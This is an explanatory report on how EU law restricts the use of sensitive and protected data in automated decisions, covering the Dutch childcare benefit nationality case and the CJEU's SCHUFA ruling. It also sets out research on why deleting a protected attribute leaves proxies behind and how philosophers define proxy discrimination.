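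An organisation also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a public task. Data that pass these tests may still fall under the stricter rules on special categories.

### Special category data and their exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 10 generally allows the processing of data about criminal convictions only under official control or with specific legal authorisation.

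Article 9 has ten exceptions. An organisation may process the data if the person gives explicit consent or has made the data public herself, as a member of parliament does with her party membership. Employers may process health data where employment or social security law requires it, and hospitals may do so to treat patients. A national law may allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The other exceptions concern emergencies, associations such as churches and unions, legal claims, public health, and research. Without such exceptions, a public body could not pay a disability benefit, because it could not find out who was disabled.

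Consent is the exception most useful to a private company, but also the one most open to pressure, because an applicant who needs a loan may agree to almost anything. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, lenders may not use special category data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, even with the consumer's consent. They may not use social networks as a source either. National rules under the directive have applied since 20 November 2026. The directive does not cover life insurers, which can still ask for consent to see medical records if national law permits it.

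### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefit checks

Nationality is not on Article 9's list, and the EU's main directive against race discrimination has an express exception for different treatment based on nationality. The general principles of data protection law can still rule out the use of nationality, as a Dutch case shows.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It used a model trained on past cases to estimate the risk that an application was wrong, and officials then checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch.

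Nationality is relevant to this benefit because a parent who is not Dutch must have the right to live in the Netherlands, so the authority needs some information about her status. But a yes-or-no column for Dutch nationality is a poor measure of that right. Suppose two mothers submit applications that are identical except that one mother is Dutch and the other is a Polish citizen working lawfully in Rotterdam. Both are entitled to the benefit, but the model could select the Polish mother's file for checking because she is not Dutch.

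The Dutch data protection authority published its findings in July 2020. It identified three unlawful practices:

- The tax authority had kept records of second nationalities held by Dutch citizens, although these had no bearing on entitlement. It should have deleted them in January 2014, but in May 2018 its systems still held them for about 1.4 million people.
- It had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator in the risk model.
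- It had used nationality to look for organised fraud. After a report of possible fraud by a group of Ghanaian nationals, for example, officials searched for all applicants with that nationality.

The data protection authority concluded that none of these uses was necessary for the public task the tax authority relied on. It also found that the risk model and the fraud searches were discriminatory, because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. Discriminatory processing is unfair, and Article 5 also requires fairness. The tax authority stopped using the indicator in the model in October 2018 and stopped the searches by nationality in early 2019. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined it 2.75 million euros.

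These checks were part of a larger scandal, in which the state wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The nationality column was only part of the cause, because officials also applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a small error, such as a missing contribution. A model without the column would have selected somewhat different families, but officials would have treated them just as harshly.

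### Decisions that no human takes

Because Dutch officials reviewed the selected files, the case depended on the GDPR's general principles. Article 22 adds rules for decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it.

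1. Does a human take the decision? Someone who merely clicks "confirm" does not count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts automatically, because the human part in the process was little more than symbolic.
2. If no human decides, does an exception apply? The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent.
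3. Are there safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.
4. Does the decision rely on special category data? Article 22(4) forbids this unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

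The last step removes eight of the ten exceptions in Article 9. A hospital may hold a patient's diagnosis to treat her, but it may not rely on that exception to let software alone decide whether she gets a payment plan. A lender may not use a politician's party membership in a fully automated refusal without her explicit consent or a suitable law, even though her membership is public.

Companies could once avoid many of these rules by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In the case behind the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete incorrect data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

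The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. On SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have been fully accountable, because Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, which did not decide on loans, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. Under the judgment, a credit agency needs its own exception under Article 22 and must observe the limit on special category data. The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. It probably does not cover a bank that weighs the score against several other facts and often departs from it.

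The person affected also needs to know which data the software used. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it. The company might instead explain how far a change in her data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of two.

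Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, had invoked trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company doing so must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This makes it harder to hide a barred input in a secret formula, although the review happens only if someone complains.

### Bans in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Unlike much of the GDPR, the two discussed here have no exception for consent. They ban certain practices rather than the use of particular data fields.

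The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of an insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums. The condition about unrelated settings resembles Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, but it is met only if using the data in the new setting harms the person.

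The Act also forbids biometric categorisation systems that use a person's body or face to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A landlord may not use software that guesses applicants' religion from their photographs. Software that estimates age or sex falls outside this ban, though other rules may apply. The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, so a developer may check whether a set of training photographs includes enough people with dark skin. In June 2026, Parliament approved amendments that kept the Act's main provisions and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

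### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The GDPR may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament had no position by 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), though Rudl expected one in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only once Parliament has a position. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments tabled in Parliament to the privacy provisions alone.

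The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and to widen the contract exception. At present, a lender that receives ten applications a day may struggle to show that automation is necessary, because an employee could easily read them. Under the proposal, it could automate the decisions anyway.

The Council's first draft deleted this change, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*. A later draft, dated 21 May 2026, brought back a reworked version (Council of the EU, 2026). It restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but allowed companies to automate a contractual decision even if a human could take it. It also kept the limit on special category data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*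 and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) summarise the October position without mentioning Article 22, so they do not show whether the May wording survived.

Another amendment would add an exception to Article 9 for special category data that incidentally end up in an AI system's training material. Suppose a lender trains a model on old customer emails, a few of which mention an illness. Under the May draft, the lender would have to try to keep such data out and erase any it found. If erasing them took a manifestly disproportionate effort, it could leave them in place but would have to prevent the model from using them to produce outputs. The Brussels Times reports that the October position keeps an exception of this kind and adds safeguards. EDRi objects that sensitive data could then remain inside AI systems. Under the May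 draft, the lender still could not score applicants on their health, and it would have to show that a model trained on the emails was not doing so.

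## Why does deleting a protected attribute leave its information behind?

When a lender deletes the race column from its records, proxies such as postcodes, surnames, jobs and purchases still carry much of the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, meaning that the same fact is recorded both in its own column and in pieces across other columns. Ceccon and colleagues say this is why "fairness through unawareness", the attempt to prevent discrimination by withholding protected attributes from a model, is ineffective. A model trained to predict as well as it can from the remaining inputs can use the information about race in them without any step that guesses an applicant's race.

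### A postcode with no effect of its own

Suppose 20 per cent of borrowers in group A default and 10 per cent in group B, wherever they live. The lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers in each of two postcodes. Group A makes up 80 per cent of the borrowers in postcode 1 and 20 per cent in postcode 2. The lender deletes the group column and trains a blind model with postcode as its only input.

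In postcode 1, 160 of the 800 A borrowers and 20 of the 200 B borrowers defaulted. That is 180 defaults in 1,000, so the model scores everyone there at 18 per cent. In postcode 2, 40 A borrowers and 80 B borrowers defaulted, so the score is 12 per cent. The model has learned to use postcode as a predictor, even though moving from one postcode to the other would not change anybody's risk.

The general rule behind this uses three symbols. Y is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), X is everything the model receives about a person, and a is a group. A well-trained model estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome among people with inputs X, and that average always breaks down as follows:

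E[Y|X] = Σₐ E[Y|X,a] × P(a|X)

The first term on the right is the average outcome among members of group a who have those inputs. The second is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group a. For postcode 1 the sum is 20 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 18. The equation holds for any data, so an accurate blind model weights each group's average by the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to that group, even if its builders never thought about groups.

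A member of group B in postcode 1 has a 10 per cent risk but gets a score of 18, because most of her neighbours belong to group A. A member of group A in postcode 2 has a 20 per cent risk but gets a score of 12. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 15, it turns away 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

Deletion does achieve something here. An aware model would score A at 20 and B at 10, a gap of 10 points. Under the blind model the average score is 16.8 for A and 13.2 for B, so the gap shrinks to 3.6. How much survives depends on segregation. If the postcodes were 95 and 5 per cent A, the gap would be 8.1 points, and if they were completely segregated, deleting the group column would change nothing. (In this example the surviving share of the gap is the square of the correlation between postcode and group: 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81.)

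### Omitted variables

Economists call this effect omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true relationship is Y = α + βx + γg + ε, where α is a constant, x is an input, g is group membership and ε is chance. Regressing Y on x alone gives β + γδ instead of β, where δ measures how much group membership changes with x. In the postcode example, β is 0, γ is 10 points and δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The estimated effect of living in postcode 1 is therefore 6 points, which is the difference between 18 and 12.

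Living in postcode 1 doesn't cause defaults, but it does help a lender predict them, because 18 per cent of new borrowers there will default. Checking the model's accuracy therefore doesn't expose the problem. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned that data mining can find useful regularities that are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

Real postcodes may also affect risk independently of group membership. If a factory closure in postcode 1 added 2 points to everyone's risk there, the model would learn a difference of 8 points, and nobody could tell from the weight that 2 came from the closure and 6 from the missing group column. Separating the two effects requires data on group membership, which one proposed repair restores for training only.

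### Weak signals that add up

Few single inputs are as revealing as a segregated postcode, but many weaker clues can be combined to infer a person's group. If a certain purchase appears in the records of two thirds of group A and one third of group B, and the groups are equally large, a guess based on that purchase alone will be right 67 per cent of the time. A guess that follows the majority of 11 such clues will be right 88 per cent of the time, and with 25 clues this rises to 96 per cent. These figures assume that the clues are independent within each group. Real clues overlap (people who buy one baby product buy others), so reaching the same accuracy takes more of them, but a lender with a year of shopping history has thousands.

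Some columns identify a trait only in combination. Suppose that half of each group rents and half is over 50, but the renters are all over 50 in group A and all younger in group B. Neither age nor renting alone helps predict a person's group, but together they identify it with certainty. A model can use this only if it lets the effect of renting depend on age, so a model that just adds up a weight for each column can't.

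Flexible models can also pick up a protected attribute through curved relationships that a linear model misses. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020), a study of US mortgages, considers a group whose members are more likely to have extreme values of some input. To put this case into numbers, suppose 500 borrowers have low incomes, 1,000 have middle incomes and 500 have high incomes. Group A makes up 80 per cent of both the low and high bands and 20 per cent of the middle one, and the default rates are still 20 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for everyone else. A straight line through these data is flat, so a linear model gives everyone the average of 15 per cent. A flexible model gives the three bands 18, 12 and 18 per cent. Both models use the same records with the same column deleted, so the scores differ only because the flexible model can fit a curve.

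A single value of an input can be enough to reveal a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes a column that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If 50 of 10,000 applicants once worked for an employer that hired only from group A, and A makes up half of the applicants, the correlation between that employer and the group is only about 0.07. A lender that screens for high correlations would probably keep that column, but a sufficiently complex model can still single out the 50. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, also points out that the length of someone's credit history may serve as a proxy for age. A 25-year history rules out a young applicant, though a short one is only weak evidence of age.

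### Traits that researchers recovered from other data

Several experiments have measured how well ordinary data predict personal attributes. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 US volunteers to predict what they had disclosed in profiles and questionnaires. Given one Black and one white user, the model correctly identified which was which 95 per cent of the time. The figure was 88 per cent for gay and straight men, and 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied mostly on weak signals, such as tastes in entertainment.

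Software can detect patients' race from medical images. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained software on scans labelled with the race that patients had reported. On chest X-rays, in which doctors cannot see race, its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that the software rates a random member of a group as more likely to belong to it than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software still performed well when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays, so nobody could say which part of the image to delete.

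Text can also reveal personal attributes. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, among them sex, age, income and place of birth. The first guess from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the researchers' labels about 85 per cent of the time. People had produced those labels by reading the comments and searching the web, so the result shows that software can replace a patient investigator. It is weaker evidence about traits that no reader could have spotted. Unlike the software used on likes and X-rays, the model needed no training examples for the task.

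In a broader comparison in 2025, Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from the other inputs in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They predicted two attributes in one dataset, for eight tests in total.

| Attribute | Predicted from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Chest X-rays | 0.998 |
| Marital status | Records for predicting income | 0.989 |
| Ethnicity | Records for predicting violent crime rates | 0.985 |
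| Sex | Records for predicting income | 0.935 |
| Skin type | Photographs of skin conditions | 0.895 |
| Age (25 or under) | German credit records | 0.794 |
| Ethnicity | Records for predicting reoffending | 0.694 |
| Ethnicity | Records for predicting employment | 0.682 |

The differences between the scores matter as much as the high scores, because an employer that deletes ethnicity from data like those in the last row removes much more information than a hospital that deletes sex from a file of X-rays.

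### From revealing a trait to using it

A high AUC shows that the information is present, which is the P(a|X) part of the equation, but not that a model built for another purpose will use it. Ceccon and colleagues also tested this. In the training data, they changed good outcomes to bad ones for some members of the disadvantaged group, for instance recording high-earning women as low earners. They left the test data unchanged and trained models without the protected attribute. If the other inputs had revealed nothing about sex, the false records would have lowered predictions for men and women alike.

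In the income data, the model trained on the original records was already 8 percentage points better at recognising high-earning men than high-earning women. When the researchers falsified a fifth of the women's good outcomes, the gap grew to 21 points, and when they falsified all of them it reached 55. In the X-ray data, where a good outcome meant that the model detected a patient's disease, the same two steps widened the gap from 1 point to 9 and then 48. In the employment data, whose inputs predict ethnicity least well, the gap stayed at 5 points and then rose to 9, a change that was not statistically significant. When the researchers removed the most revealing inputs one at a time, the false records had less effect. The models therefore learned the false pattern without being given the protected attribute, and learned it more strongly where the other inputs identified the group well.

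These were laboratory datasets with artificial errors. Facebook provided a test on a commercial system after housing groups sued it in 2018 for letting landlords exclude protected groups from their ads. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed that for housing, job and credit ads the tool would no longer consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, whom users were interested in, or postcode. It called the version without these inputs Special Ad Audiences.

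Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions of Facebook's tool. They drew up lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, so that they knew each list's composition, and had Facebook build an audience from the same list with each version. They then showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine and took the results from Facebook's own statistics. When the list contained only women, 96.1 per cent of the people who saw the ad were women with the old tool, and 91.2 per cent with the blind one. When it contained only men, more than 99 per cent were men with the old tool, and more than 95 per cent with the blind one. Both versions also reproduced age. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22.

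Facebook does not report race, so the researchers estimated each audience's racial makeup using two large lists of North Carolina voters, one Black and one white. They measured the share of each list that fell within each audience. The blind audience that Facebook built from 10,000 Black voters included 62 per cent of the large Black list and 12 per cent of the white one. The blind audience built from white voters included 10 per cent of the Black list and 36 per cent of the white one. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, and the researchers call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

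They also simulated an employer looking for people similar to its staff, using Facebook as the example. They generated millions of possible company email addresses, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. They then ran a job ad to the blind audience built from those matches. Men made up 88 per cent of the people who saw it, compared with 54 per cent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the random-number audience.

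Facebook's delivery system, which chooses who within an audience sees an ad, also skews the results. With the old tool, a list that was half men produced viewers who were about 70 per cent men. Within one roughly balanced blind audience, the people shown ads for supermarket jobs were 72 per cent women, and those shown ads for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66 per cent men. The absolute percentages therefore reflect both the audience tool and the delivery system. Comparing the tool's two versions is more reliable because both used the same delivery system, and it shows that deleting eight profile fields made little difference. The researchers did not think Facebook had implemented the settlement wrongly.

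The US government later took a different approach in its own case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, which it settled in June 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the case, Meta stopped using the blind tool for housing ads and built a system to even out who sees them. If women receive 60 per cent of an ad's displays but 50 per cent of all ads shown to the eligible audience, the system adjusts the bids for individual users to narrow the difference. To do the same for race, Meta estimates each user's race from surname and postcode, so the remedy relies on the same redundancy that made deletion ineffective. The department said that a court would oversee the arrangement until 27 June 2026. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same real ads with and without the system and found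 that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person.

### How much of a better prediction is hidden race?

When a lender replaces a simple model with a more flexible one and Black applicants get worse scores, the new model may be predicting better from real patterns in income and debt, inferring race from the remaining data, or both. Fuster and colleagues call this inference of race "triangulation" and tried to measure it in their mortgage study.

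"Predictably Unequal? The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets" used records of 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare two models that predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. Neither model received race. The older type, a logistic regression, sorted income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value into bands and added up the weights. The newer type, a random forest, averaged many decision trees and could treat the same income differently at different credit scores. On loans held back for testing, the logistic regression explained 2.8 per cent of the variation in default and the random forest explained 3.2 per cent. Both figures are small because few borrowers defaulted.

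The same inputs carried some information about race. When the researchers used them to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, the random forest explained 8.1 per cent of the variation and the regression 6.2 per cent. But the random forest was only slightly better at ranking borrowers by how likely they were to be Black or Hispanic, with an AUC of 0.753 compared with 0.749 for the regression.

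To test whether the random forest predicted default better mainly because it reconstructed race, Fuster and colleagues gave race to the older regression model. If so, the regression should then have predicted about as well, but it did not. Measured by AUC or by the variation explained, race accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement, even when the regression could combine it with other inputs, and the flexible technology accounted for the rest. Race's share of the improvement in precision was nearly a third in one version of the calculation, so the size of its role depends somewhat on the measure. In their summary for VoxEU, the researchers conclude that flexibility rather than triangulation was the main source of the unequal effects.

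The effects still differed by race. In a simulated market where competing lenders set interest rates from the predictions, the random forest raised the share of Black applicants who got a loan from 77.7 to 79.3 per cent. But the average rate for Black borrowers went from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while white non-Hispanic borrowers' rates fell slightly. Individual rates also spread further apart, and more so for Black borrowers than for white ones.

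This is good evidence against the assumption that any racial gap in the results of a model that isn't given race comes from the model inferring race from other inputs. It is weaker evidence about lenders today. The mortgage models used a short list of conventional inputs, such as income, credit score, loan size and state, which predicted race only moderately well. A lender with shopping records and bank transactions has far more data from which to infer race. The test also treats race as separate from the patterns that a more flexible model finds, although some of those patterns, such as the effect of a low credit score combined with a low income, may themselves reflect past discrimination.

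### When deletion works

The equation also shows that deleting an attribute removes its information if the remaining inputs reveal nothing about the group, so that P(a|X) is the same for everybody. If both postcodes in the example were half A and half B, the blind model would score every applicant at 15 per cent, and nobody's score would depend on their neighbours' group. This condition has to hold for all the inputs together, because columns that reveal nothing individually can reveal a lot in combination, as with the older renters.

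Deletion also works where the attribute adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. Suppose group A defaults more often than group B only because fewer of its members have savings. In both groups, 25 per cent of borrowers without savings default, compared with 5 per cent of those with savings. Three quarters of A and one quarter of B have no savings, so the overall default rates are 20 and 10 per cent, as before. If the lender adds savings to its model, borrowers without savings score 25, those with savings score 5, and postcode no longer carries any weight. The B resident of postcode 1 who was scored at 18 now gets 5 if she has savings, and her score would be the same if the model included her group.

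More data can therefore solve the problem or make it worse. Extra inputs help a model identify the group, but they may also supply the real reasons for default, and then group membership no longer helps predict it. Which effect is stronger depends on the data. If a lender collects browsing histories but still knows nothing about savings, the extra data will probably do more to identify the group than to explain default.

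Even complete success in this sense does not equalise results. With savings in the model, the average score is 20 for group A and 10 for group B, a gap of 10 points, compared with 3.6 when the model had only postcode. The model no longer penalises anyone for belonging to A or for living near its members, but it reflects the whole difference in savings. A lender that adds savings could therefore comply better with an input rule on group membership but do worse under an outcome rule.

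Real data seldom meet either condition exactly. Even the weakest inputs in Ceccon and colleagues' comparison predicted ethnicity better than chance. In the reoffending data, the AUC was only 0.69, yet the blind model's rate of correctly identifying defendants who would not reoffend was 17 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. This gap existed before the researchers falsified any records.

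## What makes a variable a proxy, and when is using one wrong?

"Postcode is a proxy for race" may mean only that people of different races tend to live in different places. "The lender's model uses postcode as a proxy for race" is a stronger claim, because it describes what the model does with that pattern. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared the definitions researchers use and found no set of conditions that was clearly both necessary and sufficient. The choice of definition affects what a ban on proxies would cover. A fire service's strength test, for instance, is a proxy for sex under some definitions but not others.

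### Competing definitions

Under the broadest definition, a variable is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute. Almost every input correlates with it at least weakly, and Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing". The correlation also depends on where they look, since it might be strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. Even a strong correlation may not show that the variable stands in for race. The gene variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, but someone who uses a test for it to predict the disease is hardly using it to infer race.

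Niki Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be a variable that the protected attribute influences, directly or through other variables, as when sex influences which subject people study. Someone must then decide which of these variables to label as proxies. A model discriminates by proxy if changing the variable, along with everything that depends on it, would change the prediction. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe a hiring model that gives a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Degree subject could still count as a proxy for sex, because people who study software engineering start programming earlier.

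The causal definition excludes correlations that arise from a common cause, and Tschantz gives a case where this seems wrong. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical bills could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Low bills don't cause this willingness, since both come from good health, but the question still works well as a proxy.

Anupam Datta and colleagues define a proxy as a component of a model, either an input or something the model computes from several inputs, that meets two conditions. The component and the protected attribute must predict each other, perfectly in the strict version of the definition and approximately in a relaxed one. Changing the component while everything else stays fixed must also change the output for at least one possible person. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, for example, a locker number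 reveals its user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number. By this definition, the proxy is the changing room, which a model can work out from the locker number.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a variable as a proxy if, in some context, the protected attribute can be logically deduced from its value. In the paper's example from German credit records, none of the women who were single had borrowed money for a car. An approval that depends on the applicant being single and wanting a car loan therefore applies only to men, even though sex is not one of its conditions.

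*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination if the practice's usefulness derives "at least in part" from that effect. In its hypothetical example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices mostly affect Black customers, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that already included race. The test is therefore whether the variable loses predictive power when the model also includes the protected attribute.

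In its oldest sense, proxy discrimination means deliberately choosing a variable to disadvantage a group. After US laws banned racial discrimination in finance, many banks and insurers refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, often to avoid Black customers. This practice is known as redlining. Under this intention-based definition, a variable that software finds by itself is almost never a proxy.

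### Four cases

Suppose a US lender scores applicants partly by postcode, a hiring model marks down graduates of a women's college, a fire service requires applicants to pass a strength test, and a car insurer that may not use sex charges by annual mileage. If men drive more than women on average, each of these four variables correlates with a protected attribute that plausibly influences it. The correlation and causal definitions of a proxy therefore do little to separate the four, unless someone decides which ones deserve the label.

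Whether a variable counts as a proxy can depend on the direction of prediction. Attendance at a women's college proves that an applicant is a woman, but being a woman is weak evidence of attendance if only 1 per cent of female applicants went there. Attendance is therefore a proxy in the sense that sex can be deduced from it, but it fails Datta's two-way test unless the model combines it with other information. It meets Prince and Schwarcz's definition if the model learned from the choices of past managers who preferred men, because attendance would then predict those choices only by indicating the applicant's sex.

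The strength test is not merely a proxy for sex. If 90 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women pass, the result and the applicant's sex predict each other fairly well. But the test also distinguishes strong women from weak women, and adding sex to the model would not make the test less useful. By contrast, Prince and Schwarcz describe an employer that needs tall staff but has no data on height. A model might then use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer their sex, and from that their height. Recording height directly would remove the reason for this inference.

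Mileage is harder to classify. Suppose low-mileage women cost the insurer 200 euros a year and high-mileage women 400, while men cost 50 euros more at either mileage. Men make up 30 per cent of low-mileage drivers and 70 per cent of high-mileage ones. The average cost is then 215 euros for low-mileage drivers and 435 for high-mileage ones. Driving more accounts for 200 euros of the 220-euro difference, and the higher share of men accounts for the other 20.

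If "at least in part" is taken literally, those 20 euros make mileage a proxy for sex. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) restates the definition more strictly, so that a proxy's predictive power must come only from its link to the attribute. She concludes that postcode would not qualify, because it also tracks income and wealth. Under the original wording, postcode qualifies if any of its predictive power comes from its link to race.

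| Definition | Postcode, lending | Women's college, hiring | Strength test, fire service | Mileage, car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates with the attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| Lies on a causal path from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Component that tracks it both ways and affects the output | If segregation is strong | Not by itself | If pass rates differ greatly | No |
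| Proves the attribute in some context | If only one group lives there | Yes | If no woman passes | Unlikely |
| Useful partly because of the link | Probably | Yes, if past managers preferred men | No | Slightly |
| Chosen in order to discriminate | In redlining | Only if someone intended it | Only if someone set the pass mark to exclude women | No |

### Does the wrong carry over to the proxy?

Suppose everyone agreed that attending a women's college is a proxy for sex. It might seem to follow that marking down its graduates is as wrong as marking down women. Hellman argues that this does not follow without a further reason:

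1. People use "proxy" to describe several relationships between a variable and a protected attribute. All of these uses are legitimate, and nothing in the word itself shows which is correct.
2. People also use it normatively, to say that we should treat the variable as if it were the attribute. This is the sense that matters in debates about discrimination. A decision based on such a variable needs the same strong justification as one based on race or sex, though it may sometimes have one.
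3. A descriptive link does not establish the normative claim. Someone has to explain why the variable deserves the same treatment.
4. The explanation depends on the context. A club member who cannot attend a meeting may name a friend to vote for her. If the club's president picks the substitute instead, the rules may call that person her proxy, but the vote no longer expresses her choice, which is the point of voting.
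5. In the context of discrimination, the explanation depends on what discrimination is and on why some attributes are protected.

Philosophers disagree about both parts of the last premise. On one view, a decision-maker discriminates by race only if race is one of their reasons for acting. Software has no reasons of its own, so it would almost never use a proxy in the normative sense. Hellman prefers the view that race need only be a cause of the decision. She also thinks race and sex are protected because decisions based on them are especially likely to demean people. For her, a variable is therefore a normative proxy if the protected attribute helps cause the decision through that variable and using the variable expresses much the same thing as using the attribute.

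This test gives different answers for variables with similar statistical links. Hellman counts attendance at Wellesley, a US women's college, as a normative proxy for sex, because rejecting its graduates expresses much the same as rejecting women. Postcode is a less clear case, but she finds it plausible that it is a normative proxy for race, because people associate exclusion by neighbourhood with racial exclusion. A university's preference for students whose parents did not attend college is not a normative proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students, because it is much less likely to demean anyone. The strength test and mileage would probably not be normative proxies for sex either, since neither normally expresses contempt for one sex.

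The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson disputes the first premise. She thinks one descriptive account is correct: a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a chain of events that began with discrimination against their group. She supports it with cases that feel morally dubious, but Hellman replies that an account chosen by moral intuition may capture the normative sense of "proxy". Johnson's account also seems not to count membership of a support group for a genetic disease as a proxy for having the disease, because such groups would exist even in a society that had never mistreated people who have it.

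Lily Hu argues that some facts correlated with being Black are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. If living in certain neighbourhoods is such a fact, a lender that uses postcode is using race itself, so there is no need to explain how the wrong of using race extends to a proxy. Hellman answers that whether a trait is a proxy or a part often makes no practical difference. An employer that refuses to hire wheelchair users should face the same demand for justification whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it. She accepts that the two approaches will sometimes lead to different conclusions.

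A familiar objection to Hellman's own test is that a weight inside a model may express nothing. A model could infer applicants' sex from 300 purchases that nobody associates with women, and reject the same women it would have rejected by using sex directly. Tschantz cites the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who hesitate to condemn proxy discrimination while it remains hidden, because it cannot then reinforce hostile attitudes, but who also warn that somebody will eventually notice it.

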